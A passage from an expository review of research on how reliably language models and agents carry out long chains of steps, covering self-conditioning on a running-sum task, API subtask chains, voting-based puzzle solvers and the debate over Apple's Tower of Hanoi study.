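Similar doubts apply to records of agents, which are models that act over many steps through a harness. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites figures for SWE-agent, a harness for programming. GPT-4's edits to a program eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. The failed edit may have confused the model, or that part of the program may have been hard to begin with. To separate these explanations, researchers have to insert errors deliberately.

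### Execution when the model already has the plan

Sinha and colleagues planted errors in a task so simple that it needs almost no planning. They define planning as deciding which steps to take and in what order, and execution as carrying them out. Someone booking a flight might plan to check the times, baggage allowance and reviews of every option, apply any discounts and then choose. Execution is the tedious work of looking up each item and keeping the comparison up to date.

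The test gives the model both the plan and the knowledge it needs. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If "apple" is 37, "chair" is −12 and "river" is 50, the correct answers are 37, 25 and 75. The words are supplied in order, so the model never has to decide what to do next.

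The researchers tested seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and made them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but within 15 turns even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had made at least one mistake in more than half of its runs. If its accuracy had been constant, that would imply a rate of only about 95.5% per turn, well below its accuracy at the start. Accuracy on individual turns fell as the runs went on.

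Larger models kept the total correct for many more turns, even though smaller ones already did a single turn almost perfectly and the task required no extra knowledge. Benchmarks of single steps would miss this benefit. It supports the people who expected larger models to sustain longer chains. But the falling accuracy supports the sceptics, because it means that p gets worse over the chain instead of staying constant, as had been assumed.

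Accuracy could have fallen because the text was getting longer or because it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate these causes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and controlled how many were wrong. Even with a completely correct history, the smaller models did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1, so length alone lowered accuracy somewhat. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the researchers added more wrong answers to the history, an effect they call self-conditioning.

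Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but they still got worse when it contained errors. Scale had largely solved the problem of length over 100 turns, but not the effect of earlier errors. A likely cause is that these models learned to continue a text in the most plausible way, and after a series of wrong sums, another wrong sum is plausible.

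*Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth* (2026) found a similar pattern in long written answers. It changed which of a model's earlier answers were correct and showed that earlier errors lower later accuracy. Adding errors lowered accuracy more than adding corrections raised it. Longer text also reduced accuracy when the share of correct answers stayed the same.

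### What thinking changed

Qwen3 models also have a "thinking" mode, in which they write a chain of thought before each answer. In this mode, self-conditioning disappeared. Accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong.

Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. A model that receives a wrong total and correctly adds 50 to it passes the turn but still ends up with a wrong sum. Thinking stopped old mistakes from causing new ones, but this measure doesn't show that it corrected the old ones.

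Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning may have shifted the models from continuing the text towards completing the task. The harness also removed earlier chains of thought from the history, and in the remaining ones the models didn't refer back to their previous answers. Removing old turns also helped non-thinking models. This is harmless for a running sum, because the latest total contains everything the model needs, but it would work badly for a long task in which early instructions still matter later.

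The researchers told models to recheck the previous total at each turn and recalculate it if necessary, but this did not work. Gemma3 models that wrote out their steps improved at first, then used up their context windows and collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic errors while rechecking.

Thinking had its largest effect when the model received many words at once and had to return only their total. Sinha and colleagues measured the longest list each model could add correctly at least 80% of the time, a stricter standard than the usual 50%. Without written steps, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four words. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning counterpart, handled more than 100. Among the other reasoning models they tested in 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro handled 120 words, xAI's Grok 4 384, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176.

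If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply that it got about 99.99% of steps right, and Gemini's about 99.81%. A difference of less than a fifth of a percentage point would then account for an eighteenfold difference in length. Whatever the true pattern of errors, this is striking evidence that short tests hide progress. GPT-5 also got through thousands of steps without anyone splitting up the work for it, although the task was exceptionally easy. That counts against the strongest prediction from 2023, that models could get through only a few steps.

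One objection is that addition, unlike rearranging cards, does not need a long chain of reasoning, because the numbers can be added in any order. Sinha and colleagues accepted this and repeated the single-turn test with multiplying 2 × 2 matrices (tables of numbers), where the order does matter. Models that had to answer directly could not multiply even two matrices, while thinking let them multiply considerably more. The objection does not apply to the version with one word per turn, since the model can't add a number it hasn't received yet.

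The results also depend on what counts as one step. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) used Qwen3 models of the same sizes but had them add one to a written counter at each step. The counter held up over lengths at which the running sum had failed, because adding one is easier than looking up a number and adding two digits. But when the researchers inserted blocks of other text, the count degraded far more than the work on each separate item.

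Real work is less tidy than either task and requires more than the ability to keep a running sum. Sinha and colleagues therefore read annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks. They judged that something like self-conditioning played a part in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for a general assistant), 33% on WebShop (a simulated shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (a simulated household). These are rough estimates, because deciding whether a step in such a task was wrong takes judgement.

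### A direct test of independence

If errors in earlier steps make later errors more likely, success should fall faster than p^n. In a 2026 benchmark from Postman, it fell more slowly. Postman makes software for working with APIs, which let one program request data or actions from another.

*APIFlow-Bench* (Wan, Nourian and colleagues, 2026) uses software to generate 13 simulated services and a series of connected subtasks for each. In one subtask, a nightly job has failed because its access token has expired. The model has to get a new token from the source given in the error message, fetch the latest reading from the right address and report the value with its reference number. Every subtask also exists as a separate task, so the success rates on single subtasks can be used to predict the success rate on the whole chain.

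GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the single subtasks. If it passed each subtask in a chain of 20 independently at that rate, it would complete 0.949^20, or 35%, of the chains. It completed 72.7%. Only eleven of the services had chains of 20 subtasks, so the 90% confidence interval is wide (45.5% to 90.9%), but even its lower end is above the predicted rate. For all 19 models together, on nine of those services, the predicted rate was 41.4% and the actual rate was 74.4%. On chains of two subtasks, the predicted and actual rates were both about 84%.

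Clustered failures can produce such a gap. A model that failed every subtask in one service out of 20 and none in the others would succeed on 95% of single subtasks and also on 95% of chains of 20, whereas p^n predicts 36%. The failures in this benchmark did cluster. GPT-5.5 completed 40 of its 55 full-length runs, and ten of its 15 failures came from two services in which no model completed the full chain. In the other nine services, all models together failed 219 runs. In 169 of those runs, the model brought the service into the correct final state but then gave a wrong or incomplete answer, and 167 of the 169 came from two of the nine services.

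But the grading also made the chains easier than their length suggests. The instruction for a 20-subtask chain describes a single goal, centred on the last subtask. The grader checks the final answer, the final state of the service and only those earlier results that the end depends on, which are few by design. An efficient model can evidently skip much of the chain, since successful runs made a median of 14 tool calls even though a single subtask like the one with the expired token takes several.

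If errors were independent, a model with a 94.9% success rate per subtask would complete a chain of about six subtasks 72.7% of the time. GPT-5.5's result would therefore fit the formula if the typical chain required only six. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to selective grading and partly to clustered failures, but they don't measure how much each contributes. Their result is a good reason not to predict success on long tasks by multiplying scores from short ones, but it is much weaker evidence that models can complete 20 dependent subtasks in a row.

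Pooled success in those nine services still fell from 92.9% on single subtasks to 74.4% on the full chains. Including the two services that no model passed lowers the full-chain figure to 60.9%. A correct solution exists for each of those two, but the grader checked steps that the instruction did not mention, so the failures may be due more to the instructions than to the models.

Wan and colleagues also ran every task five times. All 19 models scored between 85% and 92% when a task counted as passed if at least one attempt succeeded, but between 42% and 86% when all five had to succeed. Many of the weaker models' failures were therefore on tasks they could sometimes complete. This unreliability matters much more when an agent sends payments than when it writes a report that can easily be rerun.

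Real systems do worse than p^n predicts when they imitate their own mistakes, and better when their failures are concentrated in a few difficult steps.

### Splitting the work and voting on every step

One way to stop errors from spreading is to never show the model its earlier work. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) does this with a system named MAKER, which it tests on the Tower of Hanoi. Apple researchers had used this puzzle to argue that reasoning models collapse on long problems. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 (2^20 − 1) moves.

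MAKER gives every move to a separate call of a language model. It repeats each call until one answer leads every other by a set number of votes, and it throws away responses that show signs of trouble. It completed the whole puzzle, more than a million moves, without an error.

Voting helps so much because random errors rarely agree often enough to win. Suppose each call is right 99% of the time and, in the worst case, all the wrong calls give the same answer. If an answer needs a lead of k votes to win, the odds against the right answer are (1/99)^k. A lead of three results in about one error in 970,000 moves and a 34% chance of a perfect run. With a lead of four, the chance is 99%. Without voting, a model that is right 99% of the time would be more likely than not to fail by the 69th move.

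*On the Reliability of Networks of AI Agents* (2026) compares this to how networks suppress errors through redundancy, though it notes that the resemblance is structural and that MAKER's votes are random samples. Voting requires extra computation. A lead of three takes at least three calls per move, so the full puzzle would need more than three million calls.

Voting had barely helped in the running-sum test, where Sinha and colleagues had Gemma3-12B, without thinking, vote on the answer at every turn. One probable reason is that every vote was based on the same history, with the same errors in it, and voting cancels out errors only when they differ from vote to vote.

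*LEAD* (Pushkin and Abbé, 2026) compares the Tower of Hanoi with Checkers Jumping, in which two blocks of n coloured pieces swap places in a row by sliding and jumping. This takes (n + 1)² − 1 moves, which is 143 for n = 11 and 195 for n = 13. The prompt explained the best strategy for both puzzles, so this was again a test of execution. Giving each move to a separate call generally worked better than asking for the whole solution in one call.

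On the Tower of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on every move. On Checkers Jumping, it made nearly all moves almost perfectly but got a few wrong more than half the time. One such error is enough to end the run, because the next call receives only the resulting position, with no sign that anything has gone wrong.

Voting makes matters worse when the model is more likely to give a particular wrong move than the right one. If 40% of calls give the right move and 60% give the same wrong one, the right move is the first to gain a three-vote lead only 23% of the time. If the required lead is ten votes, that falls to less than 2%. The number of steps therefore matters less than whether the model's worst step is more often right than wrong. This is why a method that completed a million moves of one puzzle can fail on another that takes fewer than 200.

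Pushkin and Abbé's remedy is to give the model back a little context. Their system, also named LEAD, first asks for the next move several times and accepts it if all the answers agree. If they don't, the model writes out eight moves in a row, starting from the current position and also from the one before. The system discards any sequence that contradicts moves already made, then counts the remaining proposals for the disputed move. Looking ahead helps because a wrong move often leads to a contradiction a few moves later, which the model can then detect. With this method, o4-mini solved Checkers Jumping up to n = 13, whereas strict splitting failed beyond n = 11.

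Isolating each move from the ones before it is not always best. On larger puzzles, GPT-5.2 did better when it could choose how many moves to make before each restart than when it was restarted after every move. If its first move was right, the next several tended to be right too. Self-conditioning can therefore also work in a model's favor, with correct earlier moves helping it get later ones right. Different models struggled with different moves, so the difficulty did not come from the puzzle alone, and a system that combined several models might avoid some of these hard moves.

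### When the first step is the wrong one

In all of these puzzles, the researchers provided the plan. In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when the model has to choose its own path. They used questions that require following links in a database, such as from a writer to a birthplace to a country. The model saw a part of the database guaranteed to contain a path to the answer, but had to decide which link to follow at each step.

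The main diagnosis used LLaMA 3.1 8B, a fairly small model from Meta, with three ways of choosing links. The first followed whichever link looked best at that moment. The second, beam search, kept several promising paths and ranked them by how good their steps had looked so far. The third looked ahead, trying out the next few links before making a choice.

Accuracy fell quickly on longer paths when the model chose one link at a time. Beam search helped only a little, while lookahead slowed the decline. The model usually first went wrong at its first choice, where it took an attractive link that led to a dead end. All three methods did equally well when Wang and colleagues forced the model to take the correct first link, and all three failed when it was forced to take the attractive bad one.

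They also prove that no fixed number of parallel paths solves this in every case. For any way of scoring single steps, there is a problem in which the right first step scores so low that the search drops it immediately. In some of these problems, looking just one step ahead is enough to find the best path. Their system, FLARE, simulates what might follow from each option, uses the results to choose one action and then plans again from the new position. They report that LLaMA-8B with FLARE often did better than OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o with ordinary step-by-step reasoning.

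This explains Newport's complaint about planning better than his own argument from architecture does. Every step can be right by the model's own standard while the chain heads in the wrong direction, a failure that p^n does not describe. Greater per-step accuracy won't help if "accurate" means only that a step looks good at the time.

The paper's general conclusion, that reasoning is not planning, is harder to accept, because Wang and colleagues define reasoning as always taking the step with the best immediate score, and the conclusion more or less follows from that definition. A chain of thought may look ahead in words, as in "if I go this way, I'll need the birthplace, and it isn't listed". Wang and colleagues answer that reinforcement learning builds its planning into the network beforehand and leaves no way to revise an early commitment. But reasoning models can write down an option,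 follow it and abandon it before they give an answer. An experiment on LLaMA 3.1 8B can't settle how well they do this.

### Whether the success belongs to the model

MAKER's million-move solution arguably involved little sustained reasoning, because no single model call worked through a long chain of steps. The harness stored the disk positions, counted the votes and determined when to go on to the next move. The table shows how the division of work between model and harness differed across the tests.

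| Test | Who provided the plan | What kept track of progress | What could catch an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running sum, one word per turn | The researchers | The model's own earlier answers | Only the model |
| Chains of API subtasks | The model | The simulated service and the conversation | The model, with the help of error messages |
| Tower of Hanoi with voting | The researchers | The harness | Disagreement between calls |
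| Checkers Jumping with lookahead | The researchers | The harness | Disagreement between calls, then longer sequences of moves |
| Links in a database | The model, with a search method | The harness | Simulated next steps |

The critic is right about what the network did, but LeCun claimed that the probability of success must approach zero as the output gets longer. MAKER refutes that for any system that can split and repeat its work. It used ordinary autoregressive models, so if this counts as the "major redesign" he had in mind, the redesign was entirely outside the network. People also owe much of their reliability to such arrangements. For example, a pharmacist may have a colleague check each prescription, and we still credit the pharmacist with filling it.

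Building the harness required somebody to know two things about the Tower of Hanoi. First, the current position of the disks is all the player needs to know to choose the next move, so the harness can safely discard everything else. Second, there is exactly one best move, so correct answers are always identical and the harness can count them as votes for the same move. Neither is true of a long proof or a large program. A decision from the first day may matter in the third week, and two good programmers will write the same function differently.

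FLARE has a similar requirement because it must simulate the result of each choice. In a database, it only has to follow the links, but no harness can test in advance how a customer will react to a new product. If the simulation is wrong, FLARE will recommend the wrong step with high confidence.

A general-purpose harness gives a model much less task-specific help. Wan and colleagues used a standard loop that passes the model's requests to the tools and returns the results, with no planner, summaries or rules for retrying. They used the same loop for every model and every service, so the results depended little on anyone's knowledge of the particular task. GPT-5 also had little such help when it added more than 2,000 numbers in one go without any tools. MAKER's million moves show how far a system can get once a person has divided the work into steps that a model almost always gets right.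 To do without that person, a model would have to divide the work itself, decide what to write down between steps and recognise the steps on which it can't trust its first answer.

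## Making a puzzle longer while its rules stay the same

MAKER solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks because people had already split the work into single moves. Other researchers have given a model the whole puzzle at once and added disks until it failed. The test is clean because the rules are the same at every size, so a model that can solve the puzzle with five disks needs more moves to solve it with ten, but no more knowledge. A simple program can also check every move.

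To move a stack of n disks, the player has to move the n − 1 smaller disks out of the way, move the largest disk, and then move the smaller ones on top of it. The smallest number of moves, M(n), is therefore 2M(n − 1) + 1. One disk takes one move, so two take three, three take seven, and n disks take 2^n − 1. The last column of the table gives the per-step accuracy a model would need to solve the puzzle in half of its attempts, if its errors were independent and it never corrected any.

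| Disks | Moves | Per-step accuracy needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 97.8% |
| 7 | 127 | 99.5% |
| 8 | 255 | 99.7% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 99.93% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 99.98% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 99.998% |

Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, so if a model's error rate per move stays the same, each disk roughly squares its success rate. A model that solves seven disks 80% of the time would solve eight 64% of the time, nine 41%, ten 17% and eleven 3%. On a chart of success rate against number of disks, this looks like a sudden collapse, even though the model is equally reliable on every move.

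The test itself can also cause the score to fall. The model may run out of room to write its answer, or the puzzle may have no solution at the larger size. A grader that accepts only perfect answers gives zero both to an answer with one wrong move in a thousand and to nonsense. A longer puzzle is also not always harder. Counting to 10,000 takes 10,000 steps, all of them easy. All of these problems came up in a dispute over a 2025 Apple study, though the method of lengthening puzzles is older.

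### Multiplication in 2023

*Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) tested models on multiplication problems of different lengths. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time, and ChatGPT 55%. Accuracy fell towards zero as the numbers got longer. The same happened on larger versions of two other tasks, a logic puzzle about matching houses to residents and a problem that asks for the largest sum from a list without using two neighbouring numbers.

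To compare such different tasks, they drew each one as a computation graph, in which every node is a value and arrows lead to it from the values used to compute it. For 7 × 49, the inputs are 7, 4 and 9. Multiplying 7 by 9 gives 63, so the solver writes 3 and carries 6. Multiplying 7 by 4 gives 28, adding the carried 6 gives 34, and writing 34 in front of the 3 gives 343. The solver can compute 28 at any time but needs the carry to compute 34. The graph's depth is the length of its longest path, which shows how many operations must be done in sequence. Its width shows roughly how many values the solver has to keep track of at once. Multiplying longer numbers increases both the depth and the width.

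Dziri and colleagues then tried to teach GPT-3 to multiply by fine-tuning it (training it further) on about 1.8 million multiplication problems with their answers. It became nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy dropped sharply on larger ones. Training on worked solutions that spelled out every operation had the same result. So did training for far longer than the model needed to learn the original sizes, which cost $50,000 for answers alone and $40,000 for worked solutions.

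To find out why the models failed, Dziri and colleagues checked how often the training data contained each value in a calculation together with everything that led up to it. These fragments were much more common for problems the model got right than for those it got wrong. They concluded that the models matched fragments from training instead of applying a general procedure. The evidence is a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier, but it fits with the failure on larger numbers.

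On four-digit by two-digit problems, a size missing from the training data, 82.3% of the correct final answers came with at least one error in the written steps. A correct answer is therefore poor evidence that the model's steps were correct.

Partly right answers can also mislead, because a grader that gave marks for each digit would credit models with multiplication they had not done. The last digit of 437 × 268 must be 6, because 7 × 8 = 56, so a model can get it right while ignoring the other digits. For three-digit numbers, knowing the last digit of each removes all uncertainty about the last digit of the product, but only about 10% of the uncertainty about the digit before it. The models did often get the outer digits right when the answer as a whole was wrong.

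The paper also offers a proof that success must decay as chains get longer. If a model makes an error with probability ε at each step and recovers with probability at most c, its success rate on very long chains is at most about c/(c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assume c is much smaller than ε, because a wrong intermediate value leads to the right result only by luck. That assumption is fair for a model that never checks its work. But if recovery is much more likely than error, as in Miranda's example, the formula allows a high success rate on chains of any length.

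They argued that asking a model to write out its steps could not solve the problem, because a model that writes one token after another never forms an overall view of the task. But they tested GPT-3 and GPT-4 before developers trained reasoning models. Multiplying two three-digit numbers takes nine single-digit products plus some carrying and adding, which is far fewer steps than GPT-5 needed in 2025 to add a list of more than 2,000 numbers. GPT-5's result shows that the number of steps alone no longer stops a model at the point where GPT-4 failed. It doesn't show how GPT-5 would do on the original tasks, because addition is easier than multiplication.

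### Apple's four puzzles

Two years later, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models in a similar way in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). They chose puzzles because they did not trust mathematics exams. With equal token budgets, reasoning models did little better than standard ones on an older set of problems, but their lead was larger on the 2024 AIME and larger still on the 2025 AIME. The newer exam might have required more reasoning, or the models might have seen fewer of its problems in training. People scored higher on the 2025 exam than on the 2024 one, while the models scored lower, which suggests that the models had seen some of the older problems.

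In the River Crossing puzzle, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of lettered blocks into one stack in a given order.

| Puzzle | Shortest solution | Where reasoning models collapsed |
|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | 2^n − 1 moves for n disks | About 8 disks (255 moves) |
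| Checkers Jumping | (n + 1)² − 1 moves for n pieces of each colour | About 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | 11 crossings for 3 pairs | About 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Grows roughly in line with the number of blocks | 30 blocks for DeepSeek-R1 |

Shojaee and colleagues mainly compared Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking turned on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's reasoning training. They also tested OpenAI's o3-mini and a smaller version of R1. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. Each model got 25 attempts at every puzzle size, and the researchers discarded answers in the wrong format. A simulator carried out the listed moves one by one, and a single illegal move made the attempt a failure. The solution didn't have to be the shortest possible.

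On small puzzles, the models without thinking did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used fewer tokens. On medium-sized ones, the reasoning models did better. On large ones, both kinds of model scored zero, though the reasoning models reached zero at a larger size.

The reasoning models also wrote longer chains of thought as the puzzles grew, until the puzzles neared the size at which the models' accuracy collapsed. Beyond that point the models wrote less, although most had plenty of tokens left. The drop was largest for o3-mini and smaller for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took it as a sign of a basic limit on how far the models' thinking can scale.

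The researchers then extracted every complete solution in Claude's chain of thought. With up to four disks, Claude often found the right list of moves early and then wasted tokens on wrong ones. With five to seven, it tended to find the right list later. With eight or more, it found hardly any correct lists, and in failed attempts it often stuck with an early wrong one.

The result that seemed most damaging came when the researchers added an algorithm for solving the puzzle to the prompt. The models should then only have had to execute it, but they did no better and collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before.

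### How well the results stood up

Within days of the Apple paper's release, Lawsen (2025) replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, arguing that the experiments had mostly measured limits on how much text the models could output. Lawsen credits Claude Opus with most of the writing, and had to correct the first version's arithmetic after readers objected. But Shojaee and colleagues revised the Apple paper in response to some of the criticisms.

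A full solution takes about ten tokens per move, or some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and about 82,000 for 13. The 13-disk solution is longer than the Claude and DeepSeek models were allowed to write, and the revised Apple paper leaves out everything above 12 disks. But models began to collapse at around eight disks, where the full list takes only about 2,600 tokens. Lawsen grants this and suggests that the models chose to stop early. In a replication posted on Twitter, a model wrote, "The pattern continues, but to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here."

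Stopping early may well explain some failures, and perhaps part of the drop in thinking. It can't explain most of the collapse, because a model that stops early leaves the list of moves unfinished but does not make an illegal move. In Shojaee and colleagues' runs, the first wrong move typically came around move 40 or 50 of 255 with eight disks, and around move 100 of 1,023 with ten.

Lawsen also asked four models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 all did this with very high accuracy, each using under 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admits to running too few trials for firm statistics, but the result suggests that the models had a correct method for solving the puzzle and failed only when they had to write out all the moves themselves.

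Shojaee and colleagues answer that the program is well known and probably in the training data. They compare the request to letting a student use software in an exam meant to test integration by hand. They also ask how anyone can expect a model to write complex code if it can't carry out a sequence of steps reliably.

They are right that the program is weak evidence about long chains of reasoning, because it is only a few lines long and a computer does the 32,767 moves. But their last argument is weak. Plenty of good programmers can write a procedure but lack the patience to carry it out by hand, and would lose their place in the Tower of Hanoi long before the thousandth move. These models, too, could evidently write the procedure without being able to carry it out.

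Another objection was that errors had compounded, because a long enough list of randomly sampled tokens will eventually contain a bad pick. Shojaee and colleagues tested this by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, where it always takes the most probable token. It still collapsed, and on smaller puzzles than before. With random sampling, it had solved eight disks 18.2% of the time and failed at nine. At temperature zero, it failed at eight. It also failed at four blocks in Blocks World, which it had solved 44.1% of the time with sampling.

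So bad luck in sampling was not the main cause. But errors can compound without random sampling, because a model's most probable token can also be wrong. The test also provides limited information, since each size of the Tower of Hanoi has only one starting position and a model at temperature zero will write much the same answer every time.

R1's results fit a steady error rate per move rather well. Nine disks take one more than twice as many moves as eight, so a success rate of 18.2% at eight would become about 3.3% at nine, or less than one expected success in 25 attempts. The drop from occasional success to none therefore doesn't require any special barrier between eight disks and nine.

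The record of first mistakes is better evidence against a steady error rate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got through more than 100 moves with ten disks but failed before move 50 with 12. This is odd because the shortest solutions to the two puzzles begin with the same moves. Moving 12 disks to the third peg requires first moving 11 to the middle peg, which requires first moving ten to the third peg. The first 1,023 moves of the 12-disk solution are therefore the complete ten-disk solution.

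If Claude was following the shortest route, it failed on moves it had already shown it could make. With so few attempts at each size, chance may account for some of the difference. If chance does not explain all of it, asking for a bigger puzzle made the model less reliable from the start, which p^n does not predict. This seems closer to the sceptics' view that a model does worse outside familiar sizes even when each step is no harder.

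### What the supplied algorithm could show

Critics had a good explanation for why giving the models the algorithm didn't help. The Tower of Hanoi is a standard exercise, so the models probably already knew the method. Shojaee and colleagues repeated the test on Checkers Jumping, which they thought was less familiar, and again found no real improvement.

But the two prompts in their appendix give the model very different tasks. The Tower of Hanoi prompt describes the recursive method that produces the shortest solution. The model has no choices to make, although it must keep track of which smaller stack it is moving and where that stack should go next. The Checkers Jumping prompt describes a search procedure, in which the model tries every possible move and goes back when it gets stuck, so it still has to find the solution. The second test therefore doesn't settle the criticism of the first.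 Neither tests execution as well as the running sum, where the model got one simple instruction at a time.

Pushkin and Abbé's experiment avoided this problem because their prompts explained the best strategy for both puzzles. Even so, there were a few moves of Checkers Jumping that o4-mini usually got wrong. This supports Apple's finding that knowing a procedure doesn't guarantee reliable execution, and it shows that errors can come from particular moves instead of the length of the puzzle.

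### Crossing the river with a hundred pairs

The first version of Apple's study used a three-seat boat for every River Crossing puzzle with more than three pairs. Lawsen pointed out that the puzzle can't be solved with that boat when there are six or more pairs, yet the models scored zero on those puzzles for failing to solve them.

In the revised version, Shojaee and colleagues keep only the puzzles with fewer than six pairs. They say larger ones need a four-seat boat, which changes the structure of the problem. They also point out that the models had mostly collapsed at three pairs, a puzzle that can be solved in 11 crossings. This is a fair defence of the original result for the models they tested.

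Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran the puzzle with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used only solvable cases and gave the model ten attempts at each.

| Pairs | Seats in the boat | Can anyone solve it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | Yes | Apple's models mostly failed; Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble |
| 4 or 5 | 3 | Yes | Hardest cases for Gemini 2.5 Pro, especially 5 pairs |
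| 6 or more | 3 | No | Counted as failures in Apple's first version |
| Up to 100 | 4 | Yes | Gemini 2.5 Pro succeeded reliably |

The puzzle with 100 pairs is easy because, with four seats, every actor can always stay with the right agent, and the rule about rival agents never causes a problem. Two pairs cross, one pair comes back, and this repeats until everyone is over. This takes 197 crossings, but the solver only has to find one short loop. With five pairs and three seats, the pairs have to split up, and very few sequences of crossings obey the rule. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues found that Gemini used the most tokens on the cases with four and five pairs and succeeded least often with five.

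This also weakens the suggestion by Shojaee and colleagues at Apple that models fail at River Crossing because the web contains few large examples. Gemini solved the puzzle for 100 pairs, although hardly anyone can have published a solution for that many. It had evidently learned something more general than particular solutions, at least for cases where a simple pattern works. But solving the puzzle for 100 pairs isn't evidence that a model can make 197 difficult decisions in a row, because nearly all of the decisions were repetitions.

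Lawsen made a related complaint about Blocks World. Finding some way to rearrange the blocks is fairly easy, but proving that no shorter way exists can be very hard. Lawsen quotes a prompt that asked for the "minimum sequence of moves", while the simulator accepted any valid sequence. A model that followed the prompt would have been solving a harder problem than the one the researchers graded. The prompt in Apple's revised paper no longer includes the word "minimum", although the main text still describes the goal that way.

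### Asking for a few moves at a time

The replication's results on the Tower of Hanoi were less favorable to the models. To avoid long answers, Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini for only a few moves at a time, each time starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently at around eight disks. They concluded that output limits could not fully explain the failures and that the models had a real weakness in longer tasks.

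They are right about the output limits, but their method still required hundreds of correct moves in a row and gave no way to correct a mistake. At an average of one error per hundred moves, only about 8% of attempts would complete the 255 moves needed for eight disks. The experiment can't distinguish failures caused by a constant error rate from those caused by a weakness that appears only on larger puzzles.

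Starting from the middle also adds work. To find the next move without a shortcut, the player begins with the largest disk, works out where the next smaller one has to go, and continues down to the smallest. With eight disks, one move can depend on a chain of eight such decisions. That may help explain why a model can struggle here but do well when the prompt explains the best strategy, as in Pushkin and Abbé's experiment.

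Two copies of Gemini that took turns did worse than one. They began to struggle with only four disks, and on larger puzzles they often moved disks back and forth without breaking a rule or getting closer to the goal. A grader that checked only for illegal moves would have missed this problem. The models also kept using many tokens, so failure does not always come with shorter reasoning.

The Apple results therefore hold for the systems Apple tested on the Tower of Hanoi, but they do not support a general limit on reasoning. Gemini's success on three pairs shows that one model can succeed where others collapse. MAKER solved puzzles with far more than eight disks by splitting the work. Neither result shows that a model can write out a very long solution by itself.

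### When the model chooses the length

All these researchers chose the size of the puzzle before the model started. Studies that sort answers by how many steps the model happened to write are much harder to interpret. In *AbductionBench*, for example, Salimi, Doagoye Tehrani and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on 27 sets of questions that ask for a plausible explanation of some evidence, such as a diagnosis for a patient or the cause of a computer failure. For most of these sets, the models answered once directly and once with a written chain of thought. Another language model divided the chains into steps.

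Within each set of questions, accuracy was highest for short chains and lower for longer ones. For two of the three models in the main comparison, it eventually fell below the accuracy of direct answers. The same decline appeared for short and long questions. This pattern alone doesn't prove that reasoning for longer makes models less accurate.

A hard question can cause both a long chain and a wrong answer. Suppose a model takes five steps on easy questions and gets 90% right, and takes 20 steps on hard ones and gets 40% right. Accuracy is then lower for longer chains, even if the extra steps raised accuracy on the hard questions from 20% to 40%. Grouping questions by length doesn't solve this, because a short question can be hard.

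Some of the other findings have the same problem. Salimi and colleagues found more doubt and more changes of direction in the middle of chains that ended in a wrong answer. They describe these as signs of failure rather than successful correction. But a model may express doubt and change direction because it is stuck, so the wrong answers don't show that changing direction did any harm.

They are more careful about tasks in which a model asks questions before it gives a diagnosis. For Gemini 3.8 Flash, the share of relevant questions or actions fell from 52% at the first step to 25% at the last step plotted. They note that only the longer cases reach the later steps, and that these tend to be harder or less successful. Part of the decline therefore comes from a change in which cases remain, and the same caution applies to the written chains.

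Comparing direct answers with written reasoning is more informative, because the researchers chose when the model should reason in writing. On a set of logic problems, written steps raised the accuracy of the small model Qwen-3.5-4B from 13.3% to 68.0%. On a task that required coming up with a hypothesis, they lowered the accuracy of Gemma-4-E4B from 40.0% to 2.7%. The questions were the same with and without the steps, so a difference in difficulty can't explain these changes. But the instruction changed both the length and the form of the answer, so even this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of length.

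In another task, the researchers fixed the number of turns in advance. The model received evidence about a cyberattack in four to six batches and named the most likely attacker after each one. It gave the same name every time in 78.5% of the 400 runs. Only seven runs went from a wrong first answer to a right final one, and two went from right to wrong.

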